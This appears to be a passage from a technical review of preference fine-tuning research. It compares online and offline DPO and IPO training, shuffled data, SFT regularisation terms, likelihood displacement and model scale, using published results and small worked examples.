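Researchers can learn more about what causes a failure by changing one part of training and keeping the rest fixed, because knowing which settings avoid the failure doesn't identify its cause. They have mostly tried four changes: drawing fresh samples during training, broadening the offline data, keeping preferred responses likely, and enlarging the model. The six views imply different results for these changes, but most entries in this table are inferred from the proposed mechanisms because few proponents have made predictions about all four.

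| Proposed cause | Fresh samples, same loss | Broader offline data | Preferred responses held likely | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained responses | Helps | Helps as much, if it includes what fresh sampling would find | Helps somewhat | No clear effect |
| Similar response pairs | Helps, if a judge marks down the responses that gain | Helps if the new pairs are more distinct | Helps if the responses that gain are bad | No clear effect |
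| Squeezing | Helps, because y- stays likely | Harms, if the model would rarely write the new y- | Helps partly | No clear effect |
| A model that cannot fit the reward | Usually helps | Depends on the mix of pairs | Little effect | Helps |
| A policy that is harder to learn than a reward | Helps, if judging is easier than writing | Narrows the gap slowly | Little effect | Little effect |
| Poor data or tuning | Little effect after good tuning | Helps if the new pairs are better | Little effect after good tuning | No clear effect |

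Five of the six views imply that fresh samples help, so finding only that online training works better does little to distinguish between them. Knowing which feature of fresh samples makes the difference is more useful.

### Online and offline training at the same distance

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, gave online and offline training the same loss, starting policy and original comparisons. The loss was IPO, which has a target log-probability gap of 1/(2β) relative to the reference policy, or 5 at β = 0.1. DPO has no such target. They expected their findings to apply to DPO because the two losses had behaved similarly in earlier work, but they didn't repeat the experiments with DPO.

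A preference model with 11 billion parameters replaced human judges. It relabelled the response pairs in four datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and Chatbot Arena conversations. In the offline arm, a policy with 770 million parameters trained directly on these pairs. In the online arm, a preference model the same size as the policy first trained on the same pairs, then ranked new responses from the policy as the policy changed. The large model judged both policies against a fixed baseline.

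Tang and colleagues compared online and offline policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. For both, the win rate rose and then fell as divergence increased. At a given divergence, the online policies generally won more often. Their best win rates were also higher on all four datasets, by a wider margin on summaries and helpfulness than on the other two.

Poor tuning is unlikely to explain this gap, because the offline results pooled runs with three learning rates, three values of β and either 4,000 or 20,000 steps, while the online arm used one configuration. Unfamiliar data are also unlikely to explain it, because the SFT model had learned to imitate both responses in every pair. Ren and Sutherland proposed this kind of SFT as a remedy for squeezing. It didn't close the gap here, though squeezing could still begin once training had made y- unlikely.

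### The same pairs in a different order

To test the coverage explanation, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, about 128,000 in total (32 prompts per step for 4,000 steps), along with the preference model's labels. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, apart from small numerical differences. When they shuffled the pairs, the result was generally little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came much closer to the online result.

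The online and shuffled runs used the same responses and labels, so a lack of coverage in the data can't by itself explain why one did better. Coverage could still be part of the explanation, because the shuffled run may have moved towards responses that the online policy never wrote, and the saved pairs contain no direct evidence about those.

The result is also hard to explain by the view that reward models are easier to learn than policies. The same preference model labelled the pairs in both runs, and that view gives no obvious reason why the order of the pairs should matter. Squeezing does give a reason, since shuffled training lowers the probability of some responses that only a much later policy would be likely to write. Misspecification gives another, since online training ends with pairs from a nearly finished policy, whereas shuffled training fits a compromise across pairs from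 the whole run.

Shuffling the order slightly left performance unchanged, and only heavier shuffling lowered it. This suggests that slightly stale samples are harmless.

### How fresh samples correct a wrong direction

The earlier example with three one-token responses shows why order can matter. There, offline training moved the hidden embedding from (1, 0) towards (1, 2) and shifted most of the probability to y3, which did not appear in any comparison.

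Suppose instead that the policy draws two responses at a time and a judge ranks them. Among pairs whose responses differ, y3 appears in 21% at (1, 0), 67% at (1, 1) and 94% at (1, 2), so the judge sees y3 more often as its probability grows. If the judge prefers y1 to y3, the gradient for that pair points along (2, −1.8). A step in that direction from (1, 2) to (2, 1.1) raises the probability of y1 from 0.16 to 0.56 and lowers that of y3 from 0.77 to 0.07.

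This correction works only if the policy generates y3 often enough for it to be scored, and the score is accurate. If a reward model overrates y3, fresh samples reinforce the mistake. This account also can't explain why iterative DPO damaged Xu and colleagues' code models, since the programs there were scored with tests.

Shuffling the data means that the pairs the policy learns from no longer depend on its current errors. The saved data may include a comparison that would correct an error, but the policy may train on it long before or long after making the error.

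### Better responses and stronger contrasts

Shuffled online data mixes weak early responses with better late ones, so the weak ones might have caused the poor result. To check, Tang and colleagues used the final online policies to generate both responses in each pair and the 11B model to choose the winner. The offline policy trained on these pairs improved only slightly on the SFT model, even though the policies that generated them had high win rates.

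They read this as a failure of theory, because theory predicts an improvement on the policy that generated the data. But the IPO objective doesn't guarantee that improvement. It rewards wins against that policy and subtracts β times the KL divergence from the SFT model. If the stronger policy's KL divergence from the SFT model is 10, then with β = 0.1 copying it incurs a penalty of 1, which is as large as the whole range of the win rate.

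Larger differences between responses didn't help on their own either. Pairs from online policies at 800 and 4,000 steps gave poor results. Pairs that combined a response from the 800-step policy with one from the SFT model did better, about as well as the original data. Pairs were useful when the starting policy could plausibly have written at least one of the responses.

This counts against the simple version of the data view, in which better responses or clearer contrasts are enough. It fits the squeezing account, since training pushes down unfamiliar responses when both responses in a pair come from outside the policy. But Geng and colleagues got excellent results with pairs written by two other models, so familiarity can't always be necessary. A direct test would keep the pairs fixed and vary how much the starting model was trained on similar responses beforehand, using SFT on different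 prompts. If familiarity matters most, the same pairs should go from harmful to useful as that training increases.

### Ranking well and writing badly

Offline training did succeed at the task its loss defines. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the offline policies' implicit rewards ranked 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly. The online policies ranked about half of them correctly or slightly fewer, yet wrote better responses. Within the offline runs, ranking accuracy correlated only weakly with win rate.

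The separate preference models reached 70% to 90% accuracy on their training pairs. They also ranked the responses that appeared during online training better than either kind of policy did, although their accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the original data. This supports one part of the reward-learning view, that a separate network judges responses better. The comparison is not quite fair, because the preference model processes both responses together, while an implicit reward scores each one separately.

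These results don't support the idea that offline policies generate poor responses because they rank responses poorly. Making the policy a better classifier of a fixed dataset, by any method, may not improve the responses it generates.

### Training without a downward push

The clearest evidence about the effect of lowering the probability of y- comes from Best-of-2 training, which doesn't do this because the policy only imitates the better response in each pair. Tang and colleagues again found that online training beat ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, but this time training on the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training.

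With Best-of-2, the content of the data could explain the gap, but with IPO the order mattered too. We would expect this if pushing down y- makes stale pairs harmful. It favours the similar-pairs and squeezing accounts over misspecification, which does not clearly explain why order should stop mattering under imitation. However, the Best-of-2 runs covered a limited range of KL divergence, and order might have mattered at larger divergences.

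The downward push is useful despite this risk. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared offline DPO with SFT on the preferred responses alone. DPO gained more reward with both Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. To separate the remaining explanations, someone could repeat the shuffled-data experiment with the downward push removed only for responses that are unlikely under the current policy. If squeezing is the main cause, this would close much of the gap. If similar pairs are the main cause, filtering the shuffled pairs by their CHES scores should help more. If the model can't fit the reward, neither change should reliably work.

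### When fresh samples add little

Tajwar and colleagues also asked when online sampling is worthwhile. In a simplified problem, the policy generated sequences of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. One reward function favoured sequences that the reference policy rarely produced, and another those near its most common output. For the same total number of samples, frequent small batches worked better than infrequent large ones. The difference was much smaller when the best responses were already common under the reference policy.

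The same pattern appeared in language models with artificial rewards for length. When the reward favoured shorter responses, PPO improved more slowly if it used larger, staler batches. When the target was the average length in the data, about 203, staleness made almost no difference. Versions of DPO that trained on fresh samples beat offline DPO only when the target was far from the starting policy.

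This helps to explain why offline DPO succeeds in some cases and fails in others. A policy that needs only a small shift can reach a good solution before its data become stale, but one that has to move far trains on increasingly irrelevant pairs. Every explanation of why fresh samples help is consistent with this pattern, so it doesn't favour any of them. An average gap across tasks hides how far the policy has to move, which is the condition that matters most.

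### How fresh the samples need to be

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own responses and varied how often they updated the weights used to generate them. The starting model wrote all the responses in the offline arm, and the current model wrote them at every step in the online arm. In "semi-online" runs, the researchers updated the generating weights every 5, 10 or 100 steps. They trained separate models on mathematics, where a program checked the final answer, and on chat, where an existing reward model chose the best and worst responses.

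| Generator updated | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Never (offline DPO) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Every step (online DPO) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |

Offline DPO improved both models, but they improved much more when the generator, the model that produces the training responses, was updated occasionally. On mathematics, updating it every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step. Online DPO also performed about as well as GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response against others for the same prompt, so the pairwise loss was not a major disadvantage when the samples were fresh.

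The mathematics results are a better test of the reward-learning view than earlier comparisons. The same answer checker labelled the offline and online pairs, so neither method had to learn a reward model. The gap between them remained, so the ease of learning a reward model can't be its cause. But the checker also gave new information about each fresh response, which a reward model trained on the original comparisons can't do. Better coverage could therefore explain this gap, and a less harmful gradient could too.

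The refreshed runs may also have differed in their reference policy, because some configurations updated it along with the generator. In online mathematics training, a fixed reference led to very short responses and lower reward. Some of the benefit could therefore come from updating the policy against which DPO measures change. Comparing a run with fresh samples and a fixed reference to one with fixed samples and an updated reference would separate the two effects, if tuning could keep both runs stable. The chat runs also reused the same 1,000 prompts up to about 47 times, far more than usual for offline DPO, although Lanchantin and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best held-out score.

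Training only on samples from the current model (on-policy sampling) isn't always best. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), a 7B Gemma model scored 51.2 on the MATH benchmark after three rounds with a mixture of sampling sources, and 49.5 with on-policy sampling alone. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores were 83.9 and 83.1.

Online training also harmed performance on tasks it did not cover. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model only on chat prompts, its MATH-500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. The reward model scored few or no mathematical answers in those runs, so it could do little to correct the decline. When they trained on mathematics and chat together, the score was 57.3.

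### Keeping preferred responses likely

Fresh samples change many things at once. A narrower intervention is to stop y+ from becoming less likely, as DPO-Positive does. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describe its penalty as an extra term in the difference of log-ratios. In its simplest form, the method subtracts

max(0, log(π_ref(y+|x)/π(y+|x))).

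In the first example of this report, a policy that made y+ much less likely had the same DPO loss, 0.644, as one that made it more likely. With the penalty, the first policy's loss rises to 0.798. To bring its loss back to 0.644, that policy would have to lower log π(y-) by 7 instead of 4. The penalty is zero when y+ is at least as likely as under the reference policy, so it doesn't stop probability from moving from y- to a response that wasn't compared.

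Adding an SFT term has a stronger effect, because it keeps raising y+ even above its starting probability. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used

L = L_DPO − α log π(y+|x)/|y+|,

where |y+| is the length of the preferred response in tokens and α sets the strength of the extra term.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give a theoretical reason for this combination, which they call regularised preference optimisation (RPO). Their argument is a form of pessimism. It looks for a reward function that fits the comparisons but makes the best available policy look as poor as possible relative to a baseline. For a reward r, the best value of the RLHF objective is β log Z(x). Subtracting the average reward of the preferred responses gives

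β log Z(x) − E[r(x,y+)] = −β E[log(π_r(y+|x)/π_ref(y+|x))].

Apart from a constant, the right-hand side is an SFT loss, so imitating the preferred responses amounts to being pessimistic about the others. Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy. Their result relies on regularity conditions, and Huang and colleagues show that a similar combination can fail when the set of policies isn't convex.

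In the example with three votes for y1 and one for y2, the DPO loss left the probability of y3 undetermined. An SFT loss on the four winning responses is lowest when y3 has zero probability, so the combined loss excludes the policies that favour y3. Adding an SFT term can also change the path of training. In the example with hidden embeddings, the DPO step at (1, 1) points along (0, 0.16), towards y3. An SFT term with α = 1 adds (0.66, −0.48), which turns the step towards y1. Changing β alone would only change the length of the DPO step. Liu and colleagues also emphasise this difference between adding an SFT term and changing β.

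### What the extra term does for mathematics

Pang and colleagues tested the combination on GSM8K with Llama-2-70B-Chat. For each training problem, the model wrote 30 solutions, and the researchers paired correct answers with incorrect ones. These are the results of training on the first round of pairs:

| Training | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| SFT on preferred solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
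| SFT on preferred solutions only | 65.2% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 73.1% |

Adding the SFT term raised DPO's score by 11.3 points. The log-probability of the preferred solutions fell under plain DPO but rose with the SFT term. In both cases, the gap in log-probability between preferred and dispreferred solutions kept growing. Running SFT before DPO gave no such benefit, so the SFT term had to keep acting on the preferred solutions during preference training.

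This is good evidence that falling probabilities limited what DPO learned here. It also supports the similar-pairs account, since two solutions to the same problem share much of their text and the model had written nearly all of the solutions itself. Neither misspecification nor the difficulty of learning a policy clearly explains why one extra term would have so large an effect. However, the term also trains the model directly on correct solutions, which raised accuracy by 9.6 points even without DPO, so some of the improvement may not come from preventing displacement.

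A second round of training on new solutions raised accuracy from 73.1% to 78.0%, while training once on twice as many pairs from the starting model gave only 74.8%. Accuracy reached 81.6% after four rounds. The second round also reset the reference policy, so this comparison has the same confound as the semi-online runs.

The SFT term has since become a ready-made option in TRL, a software library for preference training, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows how to switch it on. But Lanchantin and colleagues found no benefit from adding it to online or semi-online DPO on mathematics. They attribute this to the preferred responses not having become much less likely in those runs. If they are right, fresh samples and the SFT term partly repair the same fault. We can't safely infer this from two studies that used different models, and Lanchantin and colleagues tried the term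 only with refreshed samples. Training one model offline and online, with and without the term, on the same problems would show whether either remedy still helps when the other is present.

### Higher likelihood and worse responses

Shi, Land and colleagues found that, for open-ended prompts, the best models were not those that kept y+ most likely, so displacement is not always harmful. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, with six settings for each. A reward model then compared the models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other chatbots.

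Answers were best at an intermediate likelihood of the preferred responses. A peaked curve fitted the scores better than a straight line, with about 24% less error for the 7B model and 26% less for the 35B model. The runs with the highest likelihood of preferred responses and the lowest likelihood of rejected ones did not score best. Adding an SFT term to DPO made little difference when it hardly changed the likelihood of preferred responses, and raising that likelihood further could make answers worse.

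A lower likelihood was associated with more varied answers across prompts, and a moderate increase in variety seemed to help. But a lower likelihood was also associated with worse recall of facts on two question-answering benchmarks. These results fit the earlier suggestion that displacement does more harm on tasks with few good answers than on tasks with many.

These results are mostly correlations across settings and checkpoints, so they don't show that lower likelihood itself improved the answers. But they weaken any account that treats displacement itself as the harm. They are still compatible with the similar-pairs view as Razin and colleagues state it, where the effect depends on which responses gain likelihood. They also somewhat weaken the coverage view, because staying close to the preferred responses in the data isn't always the safest course.

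Shi, Land and colleagues also found a possible warning sign, which gives some support to the tuning view. Under DPO and IPO, the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens first rose, then began to fall at about the point where answer quality peaked. Under the hinge loss, entropy kept rising, but the total probability of the ten tokens fell as quality declined. Developers could use these measurements to stop a run early, though the two patterns suggest that no single threshold would suit every loss. To learn whether likelihood matters in itself, researchers would have to hold the likelihood of y+ at several fixed levels while keeping the KL divergence and the gap between the responses the same, then compare the answers on both kinds of task.

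### Whether larger models escape the problem

Only misspecification clearly predicts that results improve with model size. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues saw quality peak and then decline at every size they tried, but lacked the computing power to go beyond 6.9 billion parameters. Shi, Land and colleagues also found the peak at an intermediate likelihood at both 7 and 35 billion parameters.

Tang and colleagues compared policies with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. As the policies grew, the best results from shuffled online data moved much closer to the online results on two of the three datasets. The gap between online and ordinary offline training closed more slowly. The order of the pairs apparently mattered less for larger policies, but they still benefited from having the right pairs. This restores some support for the coverage explanation. It also supports the misspecification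 explanation, since a model that can fit all the pairs has less need to fit some at the expense of others.

However, the preference model stayed at 770 million parameters while the policies grew, and its errors may have limited the larger online policies. The gap between online and offline policies could then shrink without any improvement in offline training. Tang and colleagues also used smaller batches and fewer steps for the larger policies.

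The likelihood measurements have a similar problem. Tajwar and colleagues found that both responses became less likely with Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, but with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, y+ became more likely and y- less likely. They attribute this to both the larger model's capacity and the greater difference between responses in UltraFeedback, where a GPT-4 response might be paired with one from GPT-3.5. Because the model and the data changed together, their effects can't be separated. In their simplified problem, where only the number of prompts varied, y+ became more likely with few prompts and less likely with many. This suggests that pairs sharing the same parameters interfere with each other.

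A cleaner test of capacity would start from a single large model and vary only the number of trainable parameters, keeping the data and the judge fixed. If the failures occur because the model cannot fit the reward, the gap between online and offline training should widen as that number falls. Freezing parameters also changes how training on one response affects others, so researchers would need to track the gradients of y+ and y- in the same runs.
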